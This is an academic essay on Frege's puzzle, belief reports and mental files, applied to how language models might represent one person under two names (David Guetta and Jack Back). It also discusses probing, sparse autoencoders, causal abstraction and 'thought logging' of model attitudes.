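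To believe a proposition, then, Lois has to agree to it under at least one guise. To withhold belief, in Salmon's sense, she has to fail to agree to it under at least one guise by which she grasps it. She can do both at once, but she lacks the belief only if she agrees to the proposition under no guise. Converse Disquotation is false because refusing a sentence shows only that someone withholds belief under one guise. Lois refuses "Clark Kent can fly", but she believes that Clark Kent can fly, since she agrees to the same proposition when she hears "Superman can fly". By the same reasoning, she also believes that Clark Kent is Superman.

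Williamson makes a similar argument about knowledge. "Furze" and "gorse" are two words for the same shrub, which looks very different from season to season. Penny learned "furze" from samples with yellow flowers and "gorse" from dull brown ones, so she may accept that furze has yellow flowers and reject the same claim about gorse. Williamson argues that it is strictly false, however natural, to say that she knows that furze has yellow flowers but doesn't know that gorse does, since the two words mean the same as we use them to describe her. Epistemologists test theories against judgments of this kind, so a systematic error in the judgments could mislead them. If Williamson is right, people who test language models run the same risk when they treat a wrong answer to a question that uses one name as proof that the model doesn't know the fact.

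Salmon admits that people don't talk this way. He explains that we use belief reports to convey how someone takes a proposition, even though this isn't part of what the reports literally mean. Williamson, who also doubts that changing the name changes the truth of a report, points out a gap in this explanation. "The Professor is sober this morning" may wrongly suggest that the Professor is often drunk, but we don't respond by saying that the Professor isn't sober. Yet people do say that Lois doesn't believe Clark can fly. Williamson concludes that we still need to explain why people make this mistake.

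Another objection starts from the fact that we attribute beliefs to explain behaviour. Suppose Superman's enemy Lex Luthor believes that he should hide if Superman is nearby. When he sees Clark, he believes, on Salmon's view, that Superman is nearby, yet he doesn't hide. David Braun replies that we can expect Lex to put the two beliefs together only if he takes "Superman is nearby" in matching ways in both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reply slightly ad hoc. The reply saves the theory, but it means that we can't predict what Lex will do from the contents of his beliefs alone. We also need to know the guises, and the same would be true of a model.

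Stephen Schiffer raised a problem about the person making the report. Jane knows that George Eliot was Mary Ann Evans. Ralph doesn't, and she says that he believes that George Eliot was a man but does not believe that Mary Ann Evans was. If Salmon is right, Jane believes a proposition and its negation. If she is rational, she should be thinking of Eliot in two ways that she hasn't connected, but she has connected them. Salmon (2006), in *The Resilience of Illogical Belief*, replies that Jane is confused about the proposition that Eliot was a man, not about Eliot. She mistakes that proposition for two, only one of which Ralph believes. The reply is consistent, but it implies that almost anyone who describes a Frege case in the usual way is confused in the same way. That would include a researcher who knows that Back is Guetta and writes that a model believes Guetta, but not Back, to be a DJ.

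Mark Crimmins and John Perry try to preserve the usual descriptions by arguing that a belief report tacitly refers to a mode of presentation, or way of thinking of an object. "Lois believes that Clark can fly" can then be false when the context picks out her way of thinking of him as Clark. Schiffer objected that "believes" seems to relate only a believer and a proposition, leaving no place for a third term. Mărășoiu (2016), in *Does the Hidden Indexical Theory of Belief Reports Have a Logical Form*, sketches two replies, one based on what the reports mean and one on how people use them. Both allow reports to involve types of modes of presentation as well as particular ones. If Crimmins and Perry are right, "the model believes that Back is a DJ" may be true in one conversation and false in another, depending on which way of thinking of him the context picks out.

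### Kripke's Pierre

Kripke argued in 1979 that the trouble arises even without exchanging one name for another, which has so far seemed to be its source. Pierre grows up in France, hears good things about a city called "Londres", and assents to "Londres est jolie". He later moves to a dreary part of London, where he learns English from the people around him without translating it into French, and comes to assent to "London is not pretty". He never realises that Londres and London are the same city, and he doesn't change his mind about Londres.

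Salmon, in *A Note on Kripke’s Puzzle about Belief*, sets out the premises in detail. The main steps are:

1. Pierre sincerely assents to "Londres est jolie", so by the French version of Disquotation, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
2. A correct translation of a true sentence is also true, so Pierre believes that London is pretty.
3. Pierre sincerely assents to "London is not pretty", so by the English version of Disquotation, he believes that London is not pretty.

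We have attributed contradictory beliefs to Pierre using only Disquotation and translation. If we also accept Converse Disquotation, his refusal to assent to "London is pretty" implies that he does not believe London is pretty, which contradicts step 2.

Kripke has another case in which the conflict arises without translation and with only one name. Peter hears a pianist named Paderewski and decides that Paderewski has musical talent. Later he sees a politician named Paderewski. Peter thinks no politician has musical talent, so he concludes that this man has none. The pianist and the politician are the same person.

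Kripke said that Pierre "lacks information, not logical acumen", and refused to judge him inconsistent. According to Salmon, Kripke leaned towards the view that the problematic reports are neither true nor false. Salmon accepts that Pierre has contradictory beliefs but thinks he can still be rational, because Pierre takes the proposition under two guises. In *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, Lewis (1981) uses the case to argue against a simple analysis of belief sentences. *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe* explains that Lewis accepts both reports about Pierre as true but denies that Pierre believes either the proposition that London is pretty or the proposition that it is not. *Kripke’s Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* gives the more sceptical answer that Pierre's assent does not justify attributing either belief to him.

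Peter is less of a problem for Fregeans, who can say that he has two entries for "Paderewski" in his mental dictionary, much as other people have separate entries for Socrates the philosopher and Socrates the Brazilian footballer. If someone asks whether Peter believes that Paderewski has musical talent, we can ask whether they mean Paderewski the pianist or Paderewski the politician. This doesn't settle the meaning of the original report, but it lets us describe Peter's state of mind accurately. The number of names someone has for a thing is also a poor guide to how many ways they have of thinking of it. Peter has two ways of thinking of a man under one name, while someone who knows that Clark is Superman may have one way of thinking of him under two names. A model could also have more or fewer ways of thinking of a thing than it has names for it.

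### Symbols, files and coordination

Senses and guises explain what Lois does, and Jerry Fodor's theory describes what in her head corresponds to them. Fodor held that thinking is computation over symbols in a "language of thought". On this view, the content of Lois's symbol for a man depends only on which man it stands for, so her two ways of thinking about one man are two symbols with the same content. What she stores with one symbol is not automatically available when she reasons with the other, much as a company that has entered one customer in its database twice may send him two bills because the entries are not linked.

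Fodor then had to explain how psychology can generalise about people in terms of the contents of their beliefs. Oedipus wanted not to marry his mother, but he willingly married Jocasta, who was his mother. In the 1990s Fodor treated Frege cases like this one as exceptions that psychological laws can tolerate. He argued that they must be fairly rare, because people whose plans depend on an identity have good reason to find out about it. Critics objected that such cases are too orderly to set aside as exceptions, since Oedipus's behaviour is what we would expect once we know how he thought of Jocasta. Fodor could reply that his symbols explain this order even if their contents don't. But the argument that Frege cases are rare is less convincing for a language model answering quiz questions, because it has no plan of its own that will fail if it misses an identity.

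It is also unclear when two vehicles count as different in the relevant way. Lois's thoughts about Superman on Monday and on Tuesday are different events in her brain, but she has no doubt that they are about the same man. The two symbols in a Frege case must therefore differ in type. If our only evidence that they do is that Lois treats them differently, then saying she has two symbols just redescribes her conflict. An engineer can tell two symbols in an ordinary computer apart by their form, without first seeing how the program behaves. A neural network has no such obvious symbols, so its vehicles are much harder to count.

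Other philosophers describe how a mind might organise its vehicles. They compare our concept of a particular object to a mental file, in which we collect information about that object. Goodman (2024), in *Mental Files*, a survey of these theories, traces the comparison to the 1970s and explains one of the main arguments for it. Kent Bach remembers that Dick Holloway was in his class at school, and that Holloway said the largest number was "infinity twelve". Bach can easily conclude that one of his classmates said this. But suppose his mind stored the information as a list:

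- a was in my class.
- b said that the largest number was infinity twelve.
- a is identical to b.

The conclusion follows only if "a" stands for the same person in the third line as in the first, and likewise for "b". We could add a line stating this, but the same question would arise about the terms in the new line. At some point, the mind has to treat two representations as being about one thing without stating that they are. It could do this by keeping the information in one file.

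This argument doesn't depend on the thinker being human, or even especially rational. If a language model combines two facts about Guetta to reach a conclusion about him, something in its processing must treat both as facts about one man. But the argument doesn't show that this is a lasting file. The model could set it up while processing one prompt.

In Perry's version of the theory, files last over time, like the cards a teacher writes for each student on the first day of class and updates as the students change seats and clothes. Perry holds that someone continues to believe that a certain man is the dean if "is the dean" stays in the same file, and that a causal chain makes it the same file over time. François Recanati holds that modes of presentation are files, except for those that work by description. A file refers to the object the thinker is suitably related to, for example by perceiving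 it, rather than to whatever best fits the information in the file. A file full of mistakes can therefore still be about its object.

Goodsell defends the file theory against the possible objection that it is circular, but still concludes that the file metaphor is unhelpful. According to Goodsell, two pieces of information are part of the same file because the thinker can "trade on" their being about one thing, which means reasoning from them together without a further premise about identity. But files were supposed to explain why some beliefs combine in reasoning and others don't, so the explanation seems empty if combining is what puts beliefs in the same file. The theory is more informative if a file is a structure that affects many inferences at once, because seeing a few beliefs combine would then give us reason to predict that others will.

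Kit Fine explains the difference between "Superman is Superman" and "Superman is Clark" by how the names in each sentence are related, rather than by senses or differences between individual symbols. In the first sentence, he says, the two uses of the name are coordinated, so that someone who wonders whether the sentence is true has failed to understand it. In the second, the names are not coordinated, although they refer to the same man.

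So we may report that Peter believes Paderewski has musical talent, and separately that he believes Paderewski has none, but we should not join these reports with "and". One objection is that two true statements must also be true when joined. Fine replies that joining them adds something. We use "Paderewski" in a coordinated way across the whole sentence, which makes Peter look as if he had connected the two beliefs. We would make the same mistake if we said that a model believes of one man both that he is a DJ and that he isn't, when the model has never connected "Guetta" and "Back". Fine's account doesn't specify what in a mind makes two representations coordinated, but Goodman notes that some philosophers use files to explain this.

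### Frege's constraint

These theories disagree about what Lois believes, but they can all accept a principle that Schiffer called Frege's constraint. If a rational thinker accepts "a is F" and at the same time rejects "b is F", then the thinker's modes of presentation of a and b must differ. Salmon, who defends a qualified version, adds that the thinker doesn't take the two modes to be ways of thinking of a single thing. If we write m(a) and m(b) for the modes of presentation, the basic principle is:

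(rational ∧ accepts "a is F" ∧ rejects "b is F") → m(a) ≠ m(b)

Now suppose again that a model accepts "David Guetta is a DJ" and rejects "Jack Back is a DJ". If it is rational, it has two modes of presentation of the man. But if we don't know that it is rational, all we can conclude is:

m(a) ≠ m(b), or the model is not rational on this point.

We can rule out the second option for Lois because she reasons well in the story, but we can't assume that a model does. GPT-3.5, for example, gave conflicting answers about Walt Disney's date of birth under a single name. If we assumed that it was rational, the constraint would require us to say that it had two unconnected ways of thinking of Disney. Peter's case shows that this is possible with a single name, but the model much more likely just contradicted itself. A model that can contradict itself with one name can also do so with two, so a conflict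 alone can't establish two modes of presentation.

The constraint also applies only if the model really accepts one statement and rejects the other. If "Jack Back is not a DJ" is a guess, the model may have no attitude that a second mode of presentation could explain. The constraint also doesn't cover thinkers whose beliefs agree. Lois believes that Superman lives in Metropolis and that Clark Kent does too, although she thinks of him in two ways. So matching answers under two names don't prove that a model has connected the names.

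We might be able to measure a model's rationality instead of assuming it. Suppose a model contradicts itself about a person in 2% of cases when the name stays the same and in 30% when the name changes. General unreliability would not explain the difference. Two modes of presentation could explain it, but the model could also have a single representation of each person and often fail to retrieve it from the less familiar name.

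### Merging two files

We get better evidence from what happens when someone learns that two things they know about are the same thing. In a 1974 passage that Goodman quotes, Strawson compares a person to a machine that stores a card for each thing it has information about. When the machine receives an ordinary fact, it adds an entry to a card. When it receives the information that two of its cards are about the same thing, it replaces both with one card that has both names and all the information from the originals. It ends up with fewer entries than before, because anything that was on both cards is now written only once.

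This story leaves out what to do about conflicting entries. If "is a DJ" is written on one card and "is not a DJ" on the other, copying everything onto the new card will produce a contradiction. A rational thinker has to give up at least one of the entries, but knowing that both cards are about the same person doesn't determine which. Lois could decide that Clark is strong after all, or that Superman's feats were tricks.

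For a model, suppose that it reliably tells us that David Guetta was born in Paris, but has no steady answer about Jack Back's birthplace. Suppose it also reliably says that Jack Back recorded a certain track, but denies that Guetta did. We then train it on the statement that Jack Back is David Guetta, without mentioning Paris or the track, and ask questions in new prompts that don't state the identity. If it has merged two files, its answers should change as follows:

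| Question | Before | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Jack Back born? | No steady answer | Paris |
| Did David Guetta record the track? | No | Yes |
| Was the person who recorded the track born in Paris? | No steady answer | Yes |
| Is Jack Back a DJ? | No | Yes, unless the model changes its mind about Guetta |

The second question helps to rule out guessing. If the model had no information about Back and guessed when it was given his name, it would have nothing to transfer to Guetta. The third question uses neither name and requires the inference that Thales could not make about Venus. To answer it, the model has to combine a fact it had given only for Guetta with one it had given only for Back.

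This test still requires the model to reason to some extent, but we can check how well it does so by asking similar questions that combine two facts it already knows about someone under one name. If it usually gets these right, poor reasoning is unlikely to explain its earlier failure on the track question. We can also train another copy of the model on an unrelated statement about Jack Back, to see whether the answers change merely because his name has appeared in training again. Because we compare the model with itself, its general tendency to contradict itself should affect the answers both before and after it learns the identity. The conflict over "DJ" includes no such comparison.

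A thinker may also keep both files and add a cross-reference between them. Information then transfers only when the thinker follows the cross-reference, so transfer should be less reliable than if the files had merged. To look for the difference, we could later teach the model a new fact about Jack Back and ask about it using Guetta's name. If the files have merged, the fact should be available under both names straight away.

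If nothing transfers, the model may still have had two files. Training may have taught it to repeat "Jack Back is David Guetta" without changing how it stores or retrieves anything else. Experiments on learned identities can test this possibility. A person can also memorise an identity and fail to apply it. Transfer in both directions, with facts that the training never mentioned, would therefore be more informative than a failure to transfer.

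## What could carry a belief inside a network

Testing whether two mental files have merged assumes that the model has something that works like a file. Representationalists about belief think every believer needs something like this. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, associate this view with the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. On this view, a system believes that David Guetta is a DJ only if it has an internal state that represents him as one and plays the right causal role in the rest of the system.

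We have to distinguish the state's content from the vehicle that carries it. If someone writes "Guetta is a DJ" once in chalk and once in ink, the two inscriptions are different vehicles with the same content. The same type of vehicle can also have different contents in different systems. For example, the letters "gift" mean a present in English and poison in German.

Only a belief's vehicle, such as a vector of activations, has causal effects in a network. Later layers add and multiply the numbers in the vector, whatever those numbers mean. A researcher who changes a vector and sees the answer change has therefore shown that the vector affects the answer, but still needs an argument about what the vector represents.

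### Three conditions on representation

People who build language models often call any activation vector a "representation". In that sense, it is trivial that models have representations. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, wants a stricter sense that can help to explain why a model succeeds or fails at a task, and proposes three conditions for its activations to represent a property:

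- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible for an activation vector to get the property wrong.

Suppose the task is to answer questions about people's occupations, and let Z be whether the person in the question is a musician. Let h be the activation vector at a certain layer and position. The information that h carries about Z is:

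I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) measures how uncertain we are about Z before seeing the vector, and H(Z | h) how uncertain we are afterwards. If a probe predicts Z well from the vectors for new questions, I(Z; h) must be above a certain value. Harding therefore takes a successful probe, meaning one whose average error is below some threshold, to show that the activations carry the information.

To check the second condition, we reduce this information and see whether the model's answers get worse. But we don't know how the later layers read the information, so we don't know what to remove. Harding therefore looks for a change to the vector that makes every plausible probe less certain about Z. A probe might count as plausible if, for instance, it is linear and no larger than it needs to be. The change should also leave everything else in the vector alone, which is hard because one vector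 carries information about many properties.

Harding motivates the third condition with an imaginary error. BERT, an early language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. The suggestion can explain the error only if BERT has a state that can be wrong about parts of speech. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task, arguing that this makes claims about what a model represents less general.

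The choice of task matters in the Guetta example. Harding treats the whole pattern of activations across a task as the main vehicle, because a single vector carries information only relative to some way of decoding it. If the task includes only people's usual names, a probe may do very well on it and still fail on "Jack Back". The same model could then pass the test for information about occupations on one set of questions and fail it on a larger set that includes pseudonyms, so a researcher has to say which names a claim covers.

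Harding also sets aside how a model's states come to be about things in the world. Suppose the vector at "Jack Back" leads later layers to process the name as an actor's. The vector misrepresents Guetta only if it is about him.

### Goldstein and Levinstein's case

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models have states that are about the world. They take five conditions from the main theories of mental representation and find evidence that models meet each one. Several of their examples involve Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

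| Condition | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Internal states carry information about the world | Probes can read which squares are black, white or empty from Othello-GPT's activations, with an error rate of 1.7% |
| These states affect behaviour | Editing the activations for a square changes which moves the model predicts |
| The system reasons with them in familiar ways | The model predicts permissible moves even for boards that no legal game could reach |
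| Their structure mirrors what they represent | GPT-3, given examples that link words for red colours to numerical colour codes, could predict the codes for blues |
| Something like natural selection produced them | Training keeps the weights that reduce errors in prediction |

This evidence makes it hard to maintain that language models represent nothing. But it comes from several different systems, and a model that represents a game board may not represent Guetta as a DJ. Goldstein and Levinstein also report less favourable results. Some researchers think Othello-GPT relies on thousands of narrow rules, and others found that models' internal representations of their domains are not always coherent.

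The last condition in the table may be particularly hard to meet for rare names. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that training teaches a model to draw a distinction only if this improves its predictions. The same should apply to connecting two names. If "Jack Back" hardly ever appears in the training text, connecting it to "David Guetta" will hardly improve the predictions, so training will do little to teach the model that connection.

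Even if a model represents Guetta as a DJ, it may not believe that he is one. Beliefs guide action by combining with desires, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have stable enough dispositions to act. The best evidence that they do comes from software agents that break a large task into steps, test their work and change the plan when something fails. But users set these agents' goals. The agents that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss also start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model does.

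Quiz questions provide very little evidence about how a model would act. When Pythia-12B answers "actor" to a question about Jack Back, it does nothing else with this answer. A better test would give an agent the job of booking a DJ from a list that includes Jack Back. If the agent rejected him on the grounds that he was an actor and looked for someone else, its state would be guiding its actions, which is part of what a belief does.

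### Weights, activations, directions and relations

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that dispositional beliefs are in the weights. Chalmers describes work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who changed weights in a middle layer of the model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But the change was fragile. For example, when given "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The model had acquired something less flexible than a person's belief about where the tower is.

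Activations are the candidates for occurrent beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein hypothesize that these temporary states refer to things and can be true or false. The weights explain why a certain text produces certain activations, much as someone's long-term memory explains what comes to mind when they hear a name.

A whole activation vector is a poor candidate for what carries a single belief, because it carries so much else. Researchers therefore often look for a direction along which moving the vector changes one property and leaves most others alone. The best-known example is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Beckmann and Queloz explain that it is active for descriptions such as "the coloured bridge in SF", text about the bridge in other languages, and pictures of the bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge, even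 when asked about food at McDonald's.

A Frege case seems to lack this kind of single state, which a system uses for one thing however the thing is presented. The result shows that a language model can have such a state for a famous object, but not that it has one for every object or that every name for an object leads to the same state.

A direction is a slightly odd vehicle for a belief. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, calls it a geometric abstraction over the network's actual values, and one direction may involve many neurons. It is also hard to classify as part of either the weights or the activations, because the weights determine which inputs will move a vector along the direction, and the activations show how far a particular text has moved it.

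Mallory argues that relations between vectors can carry content too. When a model processes a text, each attention head, a part of the attention step, compares the vectors at different positions. Leaving out some scaling, its score for positions i and j is:

score(i, j) = (W_Q h_i) · (W_K h_j)

W_Q and W_K are weight matrices. The attention score depends on how the vectors at positions i and j are related, and it affects how much information moves from j to i. So if a relation between vectors corresponds to a relation between things in the world, an attention head can use that correspondence.

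The qualification about use matters because correspondences are easy to find. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses models in which the similarities between vectors for colour words partly match the similarities between the colours themselves. Williams argues that this match doesn't yet show that the models represent colours, because it could be a coincidence, or the vectors could mirror some other structure that happens to resemble that of the colours. The match gives the vectors content only if the model exploits it and this explains how the model succeeds at some task.

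This limits what we can learn by comparing vectors from different prompts. An attention head can compare the vectors for "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" if both names appear in one prompt, but only the researcher can compare them across separate prompts. The model never computes the distance between vectors from separate prompts, so it can't use that distance. The distance may still be informative, since later layers often treat similar vectors in similar ways, but the researcher would have to check that they do so here.

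Mallory concludes that we should not expect a network to have a single vehicle or format of representation. Language combines words that refer to things with sentences that can be true, and brains also seem to use several formats. In a language model, token numbers can be arbitrary labels, while other states vary with what they represent, as the height of mercury in a thermometer varies with temperature. If the model computes with the relations between its states, those relations can also represent relations between things.

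If Mallory is right, there may be several correct answers to whether two names share a vehicle. The names differ at the input. In the middle layers, both might activate the same direction for the man. The weights that produce the answer "DJ" might respond to that direction, or only to one of the names.

### Whether distributed storage leaves room for beliefs

So far we have assumed that one belief's vehicle can be separated from another's. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), the philosophers William Ramsey and Stephen Stich, with Joseph Garon, argued that in some networks it can't. They began with the ordinary view that beliefs are separate states, each with its own content and effects. On this view, someone can lose one belief and keep the rest. They can also have two beliefs that would each give them a reason to go to the office, and go because of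 only one of them.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon then trained a very small network, with four units in its middle layer, to classify 16 sentences such as "Dogs have fur" as true or false. They trained a second network on those sentences and one more. The second network's weights differed from the first's throughout, and no part of it was the extra belief. Because each network stored all its sentences in one set of weights, it also made little sense to ask which stored sentence had caused a given answer. Their argument was roughly this:

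1. If people have beliefs, these are separate states with separate effects.
2. Networks that store information in this way contain no such states.
3. So if human memory works like these networks, people don't have beliefs.

A language model also uses the same weights for many facts. If the argument works, it seems to show that nothing in the model is the belief that Guetta is a DJ, even when the model answers every question about him correctly.

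One reply rejects the first premise. Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett, think that a system has beliefs if attributing them is the best way to explain its behaviour, however it stores information. Chalmers similarly holds that attitudes can be useful in explaining a network that isn't built around them. This reply answers the argument against belief, but it makes Frege cases harder to study, because if a belief needs no separate vehicle, we can't find out how many beliefs a model has by counting vehicles.

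Others reject the second premise. Andy Clark and Paul Smolensky argued that a network can contain separate states at a higher level of description than its individual weights. For instance, the activations for different sentences may fall into groups that have different effects, although the same weights produce them all. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had already objected to treating activations as beliefs, because activations come and go while beliefs last. We could answer that the lasting belief is a disposition to produce a certain pattern of activations. But Ramsey, Stich and Garon also doubted that such dispositions are separate causes, since many depend on the same weights.

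Their objection to activations seems right about dispositional beliefs. Their network shows that a network can answer questions without a separate state for each sentence. But it was tiny, and a model with billions of weights, trained on much more varied text, may work differently.

Sparse auto-encoders have made the second reply more convincing. A sparse auto-encoder is a network that learns to reproduce a model's activation vectors after passing them through a very wide middle layer in which almost every unit is zero. The few active units serve as a list of the features present in the vector. The largest one that researchers trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, and Chalmers reports that just under half seemed interpretable. One of these was the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, which has recognisable content and its own effects on what the model says. Those properties are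 much of what Ramsey, Stich and Garon failed to find in their network.

But their argument was about stored beliefs, and a sparse autoencoder describes activations. The bridge feature also represents a thing rather than a claim about it. As Chalmers points out, there can't be a separate unit for every proposition. A model needs some way to combine a feature for Guetta with a feature for DJs, and to distinguish believing the result from merely supposing it.

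The features also depend on the method that finds them. Just over half of London's boroughs had their own feature, and a larger auto-encoder might have found more. Beckmann and Queloz list further problems, including "splitting", in which one feature becomes several. If one auto-encoder gave Guetta and Back a single feature and a larger one gave them two, we would not know whether the larger one had found a real division in the model or introduced an artificial one.

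### Counting vehicles

Comparing activation vectors directly doesn't by itself avoid this problem, because a name produces a different vector in almost every text, as attention adds information from the words before it. If we counted each occurrence of "David Guetta" as having its own vehicle, a model would have thousands of ways of thinking about him. To avoid that conclusion, we need to treat some differences between vectors as unimportant.

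Here are five invented vectors, each for the last token of a name. They have three entries each instead of thousands. Calvin Harris is a different DJ.

| Text | Vector |
|---|---|
| "The award went to David Guetta" | (2, 3, 6) |
| "Last night we heard David Guetta" | (3, 2, 6) |
| "The award went to Jack Back" | (2, 6, 3) |
| "Last night we heard Jack Back" | (3, 6, 2) |
| "The award went to Calvin Harris" | (6, 2, 3) |

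A common measure of how similar two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

All five vectors have length 7, so we multiply matching entries, add the results and divide by 49. For the two Guetta vectors, this gives (6 + 6 + 36) / 49, or 0.98. The two Back vectors are also 0.98 similar. The four pairs that combine a Guetta vector with a Back vector have similarities of 0.82, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.67.

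Suppose we say that vectors belong to one vehicle if every pair of them is at least 0.6 similar. Then Guetta and Back share a vehicle. If we raise the threshold to 0.9, there are two vehicles, and at 0.99 there are four, one for each text. The model is the same in every case, and we can't determine the correct threshold from the vectors.

Harris's vector is a further problem for the low threshold. Its similarities to the other four are also between 0.67 and 0.82, so any threshold that puts all the Guetta and Back vectors together includes it as well. At a threshold of 0.75, the second Guetta vector matches the first, and the first matches the first Back vector, but the second Guetta vector doesn't match that Back vector. But if A is the same vehicle as B, and B is the same vehicle as C, then A must be the same vehicle as C. So we also need a rule for turning similarities into groups.

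The choice of layer matters too. Suppose the next layer replaces the last two entries of each vector with their average. Then (2, 3, 6) and (2, 6, 3) both become (2, 4.5, 4.5), while (3, 2, 6) and (3, 6, 2) both become (3, 4, 4). With the threshold still at 0.9, Guetta and Back now share a vehicle, and Harris has another.

The choice of measure also matters. Cosine similarity ignores length, so by that measure (2, 3, 6) and (4, 6, 12) are identical, even though they are 7 units apart. We can measure how closely the vectors for different names cluster in real models, but those measurements don't determine which of these choices we should make.

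### Whether causal role can settle the count

Perhaps we should look at how the model uses the vectors instead of how similar they are. Suppose that, before the averaging step, another part of our invented model answers "Was this person born in Paris?" by adding a vector's last two entries and giving "yes" if the total is above 7. The totals are 9, 8, 9 and 8 for the Guetta and Back vectors and 5 for Harris. The model therefore answers "yes" for Guetta and Back and "no" for Harris, so this calculation separates Harris from the other two, which the cosine couldn't do.

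Now suppose the model answers "Is this person a DJ?" by subtracting the second entry from the third and giving "yes" if the result is positive. The results are 3 and 4 for Guetta, 1 for Harris, and −3 and −4 for Back. The model now treats the two names differently. If we count vehicles by causal role, it has one for the man when the question is about his birthplace and two when it is about his occupation. Something similar could explain why Nishida and colleagues found that different names for the same thing are only partly coupled.

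Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer a general way to test claims about causal role. We propose a simple model, H, of what the network is doing, and a mapping, τ, from states of the network to states of H. For the proposal to be correct, interventions on the network must have the effects that H predicts:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

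L_i is the network after an intervention i, and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the simple model H. If we apply i to the network, run it and translate the result, we should get what we would get by applying ω(i) to H and running it.

One example is a network that learns to compare two pairs of shapes and report whether the relation in the first pair, same or different, is also the relation in the second. Such a network might plausibly check each pair and then compare the results. In a trained network, researchers could not find groups of neurons that corresponded to these two checks. They did find vehicles for the checks, though not in particular neurons, after rotating the space of activations, which means describing the same vectors with different axes.

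For Guetta, we could compare two simple models. In one, both names lead to a single record, and every answer about him comes from it. In the other, each name leads to its own record. To tell which is right, we ask the network about David Guetta but replace the vectors at his name with those from a prompt about Jack Back. The answers should stay the same if there is a single record, and change wherever the records disagree if there are two. This test doesn't require us to decide how similar the vectors are.

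This seems to me a much better test than similarity, but it still depends on which questions we choose to count. Replacing the vectors could change the answer to "How many letters are in his name?" even if the network has a single record of the man, so we would want to leave that question out. And as the invented example shows, the result can differ between questions we would want to include.

We also have to decide which mappings to allow. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if we place too few restrictions on the mapping from physical states to computational ones, it is trivially true that a physical system performs a given computation. Geiger and colleagues avoid the simplest version of this problem by requiring the mapping to preserve the effects of interventions. They still think the choice of mappings should depend on what we want a computational explanation to do.

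Finally, real networks won't match a simple model perfectly. Suppose replacing the vectors changes 3% of the answers. Strictly speaking, the network doesn't have a single record, and we could always propose a more complicated model that includes the exceptions. But Geiger and colleagues point out that if we always prefer the model that fits perfectly, we may never be able to say that a network misrepresents anything, because every mistake would become part of what the network is supposed to compute. To allow for mistakes, we have to accept a simpler model that fits less well and decide how much error to tolerate.

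We can therefore count vehicles by their causal role once we have chosen the questions, the mappings and the acceptable error. I don't think this makes the number arbitrary. We attribute beliefs partly to predict what someone will say and do, so we can choose questions that matter for those predictions and see whether one record or two predicts the answers better. A researcher who reports that a model has two representations of Guetta should also report these choices. In some cases there may be no definite number. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that systems can meet the conditions on representation to different degrees, and the model's uses of two names could likewise overlap to different degrees.

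### Logging a model's attitudes

Chalmers proposes making belief attribution more systematic through what he calls thought logging. A thought-logging system would take in the facts about a model's computation, and about its environment where these matter, and produce a running list of the model's attitudes. In his simple chess example, the log records the goal of winning, a judgment with a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.8 that a certain move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

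A complete log of a model's beliefs may be impossible. If a model believes that Guetta is a DJ, it arguably also has a dispositional belief that either Guetta is a DJ or the moon is made of cheese, and endlessly many others like it. Chalmers suggests listing only occurrent attitudes, or only the most important ones, or searching for those that meet some criterion.

Chalmers takes the form of an entry from David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how we could work out what someone called Karl believes from the physical facts about him. In Lewis's format, an entry says that Karl believes, to some degree and at some time, the proposition that a certain sentence expresses in a certain context. The sentence may be in our language or in Karl's. So the log records a proposition but uses a sentence to identify it. This usually makes little difference, but in a Frege case we have to know whether the entry is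 about the proposition or the sentence.

Suppose the log records propositions, and Salmon is right that propositions contain objects but not ways of thinking of them. If a model judges that David Guetta is a DJ and that Jack Back is not, the log will contain a proposition and its negation. A reader could not tell whether the model had contradicted itself or had failed to recognize that the two names refer to the same person.

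Recording sentences preserves the names, but it draws too many distinctions in some cases and too few in others. "Guetta is a DJ" and "David Guetta is a DJ" would be different entries, as would their French translations, even if the model treated them all alike. On the other hand, Kripke's Peter accepts and rejects the same sentence about Paderewski because he thinks there are two men with that name. In a record of sentences, he would seem simply to contradict himself.

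Chalmers describes a standard view on which propositions consist of concepts. This view would suit a Frege case better, since a model could have two concepts of one man. But to write the log entries, we would have to know how many concepts of him the model has, which brings back the counting problem. Chalmers also suggests that we could often replace a name in the log with a description, such as "the clear liquid around here" for water. This may not help with rare names. If a model associates hardly anything with "Jack Back", the best description may be "the person called Jack Back".

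It would be safer to keep these things apart in the log. Chalmers already suggests an extended version that also records the internal mechanism behind each attitude. For our example, with invented credences, it might look like this:

| Attitude | Object | What the model judges | Wording of the prompt | Internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment, 0.9 | The man David Guetta | He is a DJ | "David Guetta" | r₁ |
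| Judgment, 0.6 | The same man | He is not a DJ | "Jack Back" | r₂ |

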